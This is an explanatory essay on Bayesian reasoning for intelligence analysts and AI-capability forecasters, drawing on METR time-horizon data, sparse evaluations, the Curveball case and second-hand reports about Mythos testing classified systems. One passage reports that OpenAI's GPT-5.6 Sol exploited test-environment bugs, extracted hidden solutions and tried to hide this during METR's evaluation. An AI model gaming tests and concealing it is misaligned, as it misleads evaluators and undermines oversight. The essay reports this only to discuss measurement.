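The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, or 0.9 decibans, so a rise from 10% to 12% seems sensible. But if the minister had not made the remark, the same figures would give likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.2, and the probability of an attack would fall from 10% to about 0.6%. No analyst would believe that a finance minister's silence was near proof that no attack was coming. The two probabilities were implausible even though their ratio was plausible, which is the mistake Edwards's team made with the cake.

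Schweitzer made up these figures as an illustration, but he knew the real procedure dealt poorly with things that hadn't happened. When it seemed necessary, the coordinator added an item on how likely it was that only the listed events would occur.

The 30-day window also caused problems because it moved forward with every report, while the old evidence concerned an earlier window. To deal with this, the office dropped old items after a fixed time and recalculated from the original probabilities, which it updated occasionally. Some analysts also adjusted their likelihoods to get the result they wanted, though rarely. This mostly stopped after the office took their names off the calculated graphs and gave them a separate chart for their hunches.

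None of the wars in the hypotheses broke out during the period studied. According to Schweitzer, the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. He accepted that nobody could judge the method's predictive value until it had been tested on a war that did happen, and he thought readers may have liked the reports mainly because they were short and had graphs.

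### From "serious possibility" to a standard scale

Most intelligence analysts went on expressing probability in words, which people could interpret very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's national estimates, recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour, which was much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

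The difference between 20% and 80% is 12 decibans. All the evidence in the Cuban replay, from January to October, added up to 10 decibans. Misunderstanding the phrase could therefore put a reader's estimate further from the writer's than nine months of intelligence would have moved it.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave five phrases numerical meanings. "Probable" meant a 75% chance, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it. Those he called "poets" objected that the numbers gave language a false precision and that readers would ignore the definitions anyway. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the editors who later reprinted his essay for the CIA conceded that his efforts "did not prevail".

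Congress ordered common analytic standards for US intelligence agencies in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Since 2015, the resulting standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has tied seven levels of likelihood to percentage ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Ana and Ben both gave a 50% chance that an unreleased model was well ahead, so each would write "roughly even chance". But Ana had read only one newspaper report, so she would add that her confidence was low, while Ben could claim higher confidence.

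This helps readers understand an estimate, but it doesn't tell analysts how much to change it when new evidence arrives. Each range is also wide enough that an estimate can change substantially without its label changing. Going from 55% to 80% takes about 5 decibans of evidence, but both estimates are labeled "likely".

### Heuer's matrix

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA officer Richards Heuer described analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure for weighing evidence without probabilities. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, she marks whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and she sets aside items that fit all of them equally well. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

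Like Bayes' theorem, Heuer's table makes the analyst ask how well the evidence fits explanations other than the one she favours. But it doesn't record how much better the evidence fits one explanation than another, or the prior probability of each. In the newspaper leak example, the report was two and a half times as likely with a lead of five points or more as with a smaller one. In Heuer's table, the analyst would probably mark the report as consistent with both, so it wouldn't help her choose between them.

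Controlled experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) tested the procedure on professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. The participants gave too much weight to evidence for the hypothesis they already preferred. The procedure reduced this bias only among those who had not worked in intelligence analysis.

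Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the procedure with colleagues who hadn't, using a task whose correct answer could be calculated with Bayes' theorem. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining the analysts' answers reduced the average error by 61%. The task supplied both the hypotheses and the statistics, so the study did not test whether Heuer's table helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The results suggest that analysts who have judged the evidence well still need help with the arithmetic, as Edwards had argued.

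### Why the Bayesian method did not become routine

The CIA papers were written while the agency was still experimenting with the method, so they describe its difficulties but not a decision to drop it. An obvious possible reason for dropping it is that analysts disliked numbers. Zlotnick reported that some critics thought the typical analyst was "a verbal and not a mathematical man", and Kent's chart had met the same resistance. But Schweitzer found it fairly easy to get analysts to give numerical probabilities, though a few needed constant retraining. US intelligence also adopted percentages in 2015 without adopting Bayes' theorem, so discomfort with numbers can't be the whole explanation.

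Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967), in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Navy's research office, said the main obstacles to using the method were choosing the hypotheses, finding the numbers and dealing with evidence that isn't independent. These obstacles matter less when analysts can count how often each kind of evidence occurs. Schweitzer thought the method ideal for identifying military units in photographs, because the CIA could study known units and work out how often ten tanks parked together meant a motorised rifle battalion. Analysts had no similar way to work out how often a finance minister complains before a war.

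The procedure was also slow. The Middle East reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, and Schweitzer thought it was too cumbersome for a crisis, when governments most want to know the odds. When evidence was sparse, the result depended mostly on the starting probabilities, which came from intuition.

The method's biggest handicap was probably that it never had a convincing success. Zlotnick had foreseen this problem. Warning analysis is meant to catch rare, sudden changes, so the CIA would have needed many live trials to get a few informative ones. Both live trials with reported results ended without a war. To judge whether the method would have warned them of a surprise attack, managers had only replays of past crises, such as the Cuban one, run by people who already knew the outcomes.

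Forecasters of AI capability get feedback more readily than intelligence analysts did. Developers release new models every few months, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right about what the next one could do, and the result often surprises them. A forecaster who records her likelihood ratios could have dozens of outcomes to check them against within a few years.

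## Updating on few and imperfect measurements

New models come out every few months, but outsiders have few measurements of them, and most of those come from one organisation. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data. Costa found that the data could not support a forecast, so he audited the data instead. His record covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

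Many forecasts assume that capability grows with training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. To test this, a forecaster needs figures for both capability and compute for the same models. Costa found only seven models with both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

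The gaps follow a pattern, so a forecaster can't assume that the models with missing data resemble the seven. None of the 35 open-weight models in the record has a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, have no compute estimate.

### Fifty-two results from one programme

Costa also counted 71 quantitative results, mostly benchmark scores, and 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. He measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares, which gave 0.542. Although 16 sources contributed, the results are as concentrated as if fewer than two equal sources (1/0.542 = 1.85) had produced them all.

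The 52 results probably describe only 26 models, because Costa has METR's 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems. METR calculates both of a model's horizons from the same fitted curve.

Results for different models also share errors, because METR tests the models on largely the same tasks and compares them with the same human times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers are a small, biased sample. METR concedes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times are probably too long, because the testers knew less about each task than professionals know about similar work in their own jobs.

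If errors are measured in doublings, an estimated horizon twice the true length is off by one. For example, each result might have its own error with a standard deviation of 0.5, plus an error of the same size that all the results share. A single result would then have a total error of about 0.71. Averaging 52 results would almost remove the separate errors but leave the shared one, so the average would still be off by about 0.5, no better than the average of two fully independent results with the same total error each. Costa's 1.85 happens to be close to two, but it reflects only how much each source published, and nobody has measured the shared error.

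Some shared errors don't affect the trend. If METR had doubled every human time, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and METR knows least about long tasks. When METR (2026) announced its second set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

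Costa's percentages describe his own record, which he built to compare compute with capability, so METR's large share is unsurprising. He lists four models he knows are missing and notes that developers may privately hold much denser measurements.

### Three completions in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The model completed it three times.

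Let p be the chance that the model completes the range on any one attempt. Suppose a forecaster begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of three completions and seven failures is proportional to

p³ × (1 − p)⁷

Because the prior is flat, her posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. Its mean is (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 33%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 11% and 61%.

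The added 1 and 2 show that a uniform prior works like two imaginary attempts, one of them successful. More generally, if the prior has a mean of m and counts for as much as k attempts, then after s successes in n real attempts

posterior mean = (k × m + s) / (k + n)

A forecaster who had seen earlier models fail might start with a prior mean of 5%, weighted as if it came from 20 attempts (illustrative figures). Her posterior mean would be 13%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 27%. Two people can therefore see the same test results and give estimates 20 percentage points apart.

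The result is also evidence about which of them had the better prior. With a uniform prior, every number of completions from 0 to 10 has a chance of 1 in 11, or 9%. The sceptical prior gives exactly three completions a chance of 2.4%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.8 in favour of the uniform prior, or nearly 6 decibans. The sceptic was misled by her experience with older models because she assumed that the new one would be much like them.

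*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how heavy such a prior should be. It describes a small program written for a competition in which entrants predict whether an AI system will succeed on a benchmark's questions, after seeing between 0 and 31 of its results. The program uses the formula above with k set to 2. On 79 public pairs of a system and a benchmark, its average squared error fell from 0.253 with no results to 0.174 with 31. Over the whole run, priors worth 8 or 32 attempts did worse than this setting because new results shifted their forecasts too slowly, and priors worth half an attempt or one attempt did slightly worse.

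The team chose the starting mean using millions of public results, yet a plain 50% did marginally better on average. This is weaker evidence against informed priors than it seems, because for 46 of the 79 pairs the program had too little history for the particular model and used a general mean of about 51%. The team had also tuned the method on these same pairs. The results support giving the prior little weight when a forecaster has no close precedent. After ten attempts, a prior worth two attempts has only a sixth of the total weight.

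Even with a good prior, a model's results on one cyber range may not carry over to others. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that completes AISI's range in three of ten attempts might complete another network every time or never, so the interval of 11% to 61% for its success rate applies only to AISI's range.

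Three completions are enough to show that the model can complete the range. Ten failures would not have shown that it can't, because even with a uniform prior, the 95% interval for its success rate would have extended up to 28%.

### Combining a forecast with a time horizon

Time horizons need a different calculation because they grow by multiplication. METR times human experts on its tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Errors in this estimate are roughly even when measured in doublings rather than in hours, so base-2 logarithms are easiest to work with. On this scale, 8 hours is 3 and 16 hours is 4.

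Suppose a forecaster expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of 12 hours, which is 3.58 in base-2 logarithms, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on that scale (illustrative figures). METR estimated 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In logarithms, the interval runs from 3.09 to 5.78, a width of 2.69. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so METR's standard deviation is about 0.69.

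To combine two bell curves, she weights each centre by 1 divided by its standard deviation squared:

(3.58 / 0.7² + 4 / 0.69²) / (1 / 0.7² + 1 / 0.69²) = 3.8

This converts back to about 14 hours. The combined standard deviation is 0.49, which gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 27 hours. Her forecast and METR's measurement were almost equally uncertain, so her updated estimate is about halfway between them.

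In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about 5 hours. METR soon estimated that its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

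The 12-hour estimate alone didn't justify a large revision. A steady climb to 24 hours would have put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 7 hours. METR's interval for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If Cotra's uncertainty about the 7 hours was half a doubling (an illustrative figure), the new result should have raised her estimate for Opus 4.6 to only about 8 hours. She said she didn't take the 12 hours literally. But later evidence supported her revision, as METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May at 16 hours or more.

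### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR reported the Mythos Preview result as "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, because the failures provide the upper limit.

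A reading of exactly 16 hours would be evidence against a true horizon of 60 hours as well as one of 5, but a reading of "at least 16" is evidence only against the low values, because a 60-hour model would almost certainly produce it. If the forecaster replaces METR's bell curve with the probability of a reading of 16 hours or more, and keeps the same measurement error, her estimate rises from 14 hours to about 17. If she instead rules out everything below 16 hours, her median becomes about 20. The lower-bound readings raise her estimate, but the top of her range still depends on her prior, because the test provides almost no information about horizons that long.

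Even below the ceiling, horizons are sensitive to errors in the measured success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points falls slowly, from 60% success on tasks of 2.4 hours to 50% at 4.8 hours and 40% at 9.6 hours, so an error of ten percentage points near the 50% point would double or halve the horizon. When a test has only five very long tasks, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 points.

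A test can still refute a forecast when a model's score is too close to the maximum to give a precise estimate. One test suite measures the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a range, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same team's earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Even the low end of the range is above 7 minutes, and the result came more than a year earlier than forecast.

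### Changed tests and cheating

A score depends on the test version, the software around the model, the computing budget and the grading method. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes in METR's January table for Time Horizon 1.1.

The new tasks probably don't lengthen every horizon by the same factor, so a forecaster can't correct for them simply by rescaling the old scores. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions and found that models one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. At that rate, a doubling time of six months on the old tasks becomes five months on the new ones, with no change in the models. The estimate is rough, because a 95% interval for the 1.2 runs from 1.02 to 1.39, and the method treats the old scores as if they had no error. It still shows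 that joining old and new scores into one trend line is risky. METR had to do something similar for its longest trend, because it never retested the models from before 2023.

METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which cut its values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or half the standard deviation of the Mythos Preview result. Anyone using the February numbers is working with horizons that METR has withdrawn.

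Cheating can distort a measurement far more than either of these. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. According to The Decoder, its measured time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. That gap is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

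Counting every run with cheating as a failure is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting them as successes credits it with skills it may not have. No test supports the midpoint of about 55 hours, and METR considered none of the values reliable. It relied on other evidence to judge that the model was not much more capable than its best rival. A forecaster should do the same and keep her estimate for this model close to her prior.

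### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR gave different rates for different starting years. The last column below shows what a 16-hour horizon would become after one more year at each rate.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 hours becomes |
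|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 58 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 110 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 275 hours |

The choice of starting year changes the one-year forecast by a factor of almost five, more than most new measurements would. A longer period averages out errors in individual results, but it may include years when progress was slower for reasons that no longer apply. A shorter period reflects recent conditions better but depends more on its last few points. If horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years, and an error of 0.7 doublings in the final measurement matters little. Over six months they double only one and a half times, so the same error could understate or overstate the growth by about half.

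The final measurements are also the closest to the ceiling. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's 12 hours doubled the record set two months earlier, which made progress appear to accelerate, but that the interval was too wide to show whether the acceleration was real.

Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the faster recent rate. METR spent 11 weeks there and studied the company's internal test scores for every model it had built. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scores come from a different set of tests, so they don't share all the errors of METR's public chart. They cover only one developer, though, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about what caused the speed-up. A forecaster might give most of the weight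 to the 2024 and 2023 rates and some to the slower one, instead of choosing one rate and reporting only the error around it.

### METR's results from November 2026

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

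Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but METR reported seven months in March 2025. A reader who compared the new rate with the incorrect four-month figure would miss most of the acceleration.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a third-hand account, citing The Information for the claim that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, the best public models had reached Cotra's 80th percentile about six weeks before the end of the year. But the tasks had changed since her forecast, so part of the rise may come from the new test. METR also publishes horizons only for public models, so its figures leave out any better models inside the companies.

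OpenAI's internal data give a 50% horizon far shorter than a work week. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predict.

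Naam is right about the level. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of task. The disagreement about growth is smaller, at least at 50% success. The rough curves imply that horizons doubled about every five months on OpenAI's tasks, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's. Each curve is based on two success rates that OpenAI estimated and chose to publish, so the five-month figure could easily be off by a month or two. But the tasks and judges differ from METR's, so this is a better check on the trend than testing another model on METR's suite.

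## Reports from unreliable or second-hand sources

METR explains how it got the time horizons it publishes, but for many unreleased models, outsiders have only what people say about them. An employee who tells a reporter that a model can do something remarkable may be right, mistaken, lying or repeating gossip. The forecaster knows for certain only that someone made the claim, and therefore needs the likelihood ratio of the statement, which is usually much closer to 1 than that of the fact it describes.

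### How a doubtful source weakens evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that a developer has an unreleased model able to break into well-defended networks without human help, and let R be an insider's statement that it has one. Suppose an insider who knows the facts would make this statement 90% of the time if H is true and 5% of the time if H is false (all figures in these examples are illustrative). The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, or 12.6 decibans, which would raise a forecast of 20% to 82%.

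Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the insider is uninformative, perhaps because he works on something else or enjoys impressing reporters. Such a person would say the same thing 40% of the time, whether or not H is true. Then

P(R | H) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

P(R | not-H) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.155

The ratio falls to about 4.8, and the forecast rises only to 55%. In general, if u is the chance that the source is uninformative, q is the chance that an uninformative source would make the statement, and a and b are the chances that an informed one would make it if H is true and if H is false,

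likelihood ratio = [(1 − u)a + uq] / [(1 − u)b + uq]

Better information can't remove the uq term from the denominator. Even if an informed insider were never wrong (a = 1 and b = 0), the ratio would be only 0.82/0.12, or about 6.8, however dramatic the claim.

A dramatic claim should also make the forecaster more suspicious of its source. If her prior for H was 20%, hearing the statement should raise her probability that the insider is uninformative from 30% to 44%. If her prior for H was 1%, that probability should rise from 30% to 75%, and her forecast for H would reach only about 5%.

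The most important guess is often q, the chance that someone who knows nothing would say the same thing. If q were 4% instead of 40%, the ratio would be almost 14. For leaks about AI, q is probably high, because reporters want to hear about astonishing models and employees know it.

### Chained inference

People often report an event that is only a clue to what the forecaster wants to know. David Schum, a psychologist who also trained US intelligence analysts, studied this problem in court cases. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin analysed this kind of chained reasoning, which they called cascaded inference. For example, when a witness says that the defendant was at the scene of the crime, the jury must judge whether he was there, and then how strongly his presence suggests that he is guilty.

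Call the event D. If the witness reports D with probability h when it happened and f when it didn't, and these rates don't depend on H, then

P(report | H) = P(D | H) × h + P(not-D | H) × f

Replacing H with not-H in the same formula gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose D is an unreleased model's success on a difficult internal hacking test, which has a probability of 40% if the model is far ahead of its rivals (H) and 10% if it isn't. A report of D from a perfect witness would have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the witness has an h of 90% and an f of 5%, the ratio is 2.9.

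If the probabilities of success were 4% and 1%, a perfect witness would still give a ratio of 4, but the same imperfect witness would give only 1.4, because success would be so rare that most reports of it would be false alarms. Schum and Martin write that a witness may need to be more credible when the reported event is rarer.

If each step depends only on the next one, a chain of evidence can't be stronger than its weakest step, whether that step is an unreliable witness or a weak clue.

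Evidence gets weaker each time it is passed on. Suppose an employee tells a colleague that D happened, and the colleague tells a reporter, who publishes it. Suppose also that each of them reports D 90% of the time when they saw or were told that it happened, and 5% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio in favor of D is then 18 for the employee's statement, 8.8 for the colleague's, and 5.8 for the reporter's article.

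Schum and Martin found that testimony deserves more weight when the witness would have preferred not to give it. If two employees of an AI developer both own shares in it, the one who says its new model is disappointing is therefore more convincing than the one who calls it a breakthrough.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Military intelligence services often grade reports with a letter and a number under the Admiralty system. The letter rates the source, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"). The number rates the information, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"). F means that the analyst can't judge the source, and 6 means that the analyst can't judge the information. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

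Analysts grade a source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number, because how reliable a source is doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. But they can't put these grades directly into Bayes' theorem. No letter has a set false-alarm rate, and the number depends partly on how well the information fits what the analyst already believes. Her prior already includes those beliefs, so if she raises her forecast because a report is graded "2" (probably true), she may be counting them twice.

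The forecaster should grade every source in the chain behind a leak. A good news agency may get an A for quoting people accurately, while the unnamed employee it quotes gets an F.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A second witness to the same event adds less evidence than the first. In the hacking-test example, where success was four times as likely if the model was far ahead, one witness provided 4.6 decibans. A second, equally reliable witness who saw the result independently would add only 1.3. More witnesses would make the forecaster more confident that the model passed the test, but the likelihood ratio could never exceed 4.

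A second source who only repeats the first adds no evidence. The insider's statement discussed earlier had a likelihood ratio of 4.8, which would raise a forecast from 20% to 55%. A second such insider with independent knowledge would raise it to 85%, but it should stay at 55% if two newspapers quote the same insider.

People find it hard to allow for this. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to weigh testimony about a defendant's guilt, including four cases in which one witness repeated what another had said. When the participants judged each witness's testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first. When they estimated the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them by formula, the second witness counted for much less. Like Edwards's students, they were better at estimating the separate probabilities than at combining them.

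### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

Until October 2002, US intelligence agencies said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. That month, they stated with "high confidence" that it had them. The later claim was wrong. The *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005 by the presidential WMD Commission, blames the mistake mainly on the agencies' reliance on one man's reports.

An Iraqi code-named Curveball appeared at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to a CBS News report cited by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. He said Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile facilities. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him refused to let the Americans question him, but passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent other agencies almost 100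 reports from him.

Nobody at the DIA tried to check whether he was honest. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that a source was validated if analysts believed his information. The Senate's intelligence committee called this a "serious lapse". CIA analysts did believe him, because his story was detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already thought. In effect, the agencies rated the source as reliable because they found his information credible. The October estimate described him as "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible.

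The estimate attributed the mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three sources besides Curveball, and each provided one report. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his story a year after the estimate. The commission also warned that a "daily drumbeat" of items in the president's intelligence briefing could look like confirmation when they all came from the same source.

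Suppose an analyst had put a 50% chance on Curveball being a fabricator, and a 40% chance on a fabricator choosing this story. If Curveball was otherwise as accurate as the AI insider, his testimony had a likelihood ratio of 2.9, no matter how many reports the DIA wrote from it. Treating five of those reports as independent would raise the ratio to about 200.

Some of the apparent corroboration was also weak. In December 2002 a senior CIA aide listed reasons to trust Curveball, including that other intelligence confirmed the existence of facilities he had described and that American contractors had found his design would work. A CIA officer had already objected that such evidence showed only that he had been to the places, and that he might have found some of his details in public sources. An engineer could have known these things whether or not the mobile facilities existed, so the evidence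 had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question.

Analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In a memorandum, the CIA interpreted "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the production units were well hidden.

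If the units existed, the inspectors might have had an 80% chance of missing them. If there were none, the inspectors were almost certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.8, or 1 deciban against the units. Very good concealment would bring the ratio close to 1 and make the failed searches nearly worthless as evidence, but it couldn't make them evidence that the units existed.

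Most agencies made a similar mistake about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. They asked whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium, but didn't think enough about how well the tubes suited other uses. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said so whether or not it was true, so its claim was weak evidence, but the match with the declared rockets was good evidence that the tubes were for rockets.

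The commission accepted that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had learned that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than any of them had thought. Analysts were right to include that history in their prior, but they then counted it a second time by using it to dismiss evidence that the weapons had gone.

The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when it was put in writing and as it reached more senior people at the CIA. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be "a fabricator". The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there were other sources. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the story at the United Nations in February 2003.

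Curveball's claims seemed to gain support after the invasion, when troops found two trailers and he identified parts that he said were like those he had described. But his identification was not independent evidence for his own account, and investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and formally declared his reporting fabricated in May. Travel records had shown that he was abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site.

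### Mythos and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command.

The chain of reports begins with an authorised test. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran it through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos. Outsiders don't know which systems the testers tried, what access the model had at the start or how much people helped it.

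Rudd presumably heard the results from his staff. He then told Warner about them in a private briefing, according to the International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Warner is better placed than almost any outsider to hear such things, but someone summarising a technical briefing could easily turn "found a way in" into "broke in". Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so he had a reason to choose the most alarming wording.

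*The Economist* quoted Warner accurately on 14 June. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how social media users then turned the quote into "NSA confirms a breach", although the NSA had confirmed nothing. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, responded that it would be a mistake to read Warner literally. He thought the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions. That is a sensible guess, but "surely" suggests he was reasoning about the test rather than passing on what a witness had told him.

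Other journalists changed the story in smaller ways. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* takes "our classified systems" to mean the NSA's, though Warner may have meant the whole government's. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* calls Warner "another witness", but he was repeating what Rudd had told him. Such articles all rest on the same second-hand statement, so reading more of them adds no independent evidence.

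The official who spoke to the Associated Press on 23 June was more cautious, saying that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and exploiting it means actually using it. Constantin (2026) reported this milder version the next day in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, again citing a US official.

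Warner and the official agree that Mythos quickly found weaknesses. They seem to disagree about whether it got in, though the official didn't deny it. Mythos may have exploited the weaknesses later, or the testers may not have asked it to. The table uses illustrative figures to show how a forecaster might combine the two statements. Its figure for the official's account is the chance of hearing that account after Warner had already spoken.

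| What happened in the test | Prior | Chance of Warner's statement | After Warner | Chance of the official's account | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found nothing serious within hours | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | under 1% |
| Found flaws within hours but did not break in | 45% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 57% |
| Broke into some systems, with expert help | 30% | 40% | 47% | 30% | 38% |
| Broke into almost all systems, largely unaided | 5% | 80% | 16% | 10% | 4% |

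Warner's statement triples the probability of the most dramatic version, and the official's account brings it back down. The official may have wanted to make the government's networks sound safer than they are. If there was a 30% chance of hearing the same account when the dramatic version was true, that version's final probability would be 12% instead of 4%. Either way, an outsider could be fairly confident that Mythos had found real weaknesses within hours, but would have little reason to believe that it could break into most classified systems by itself.

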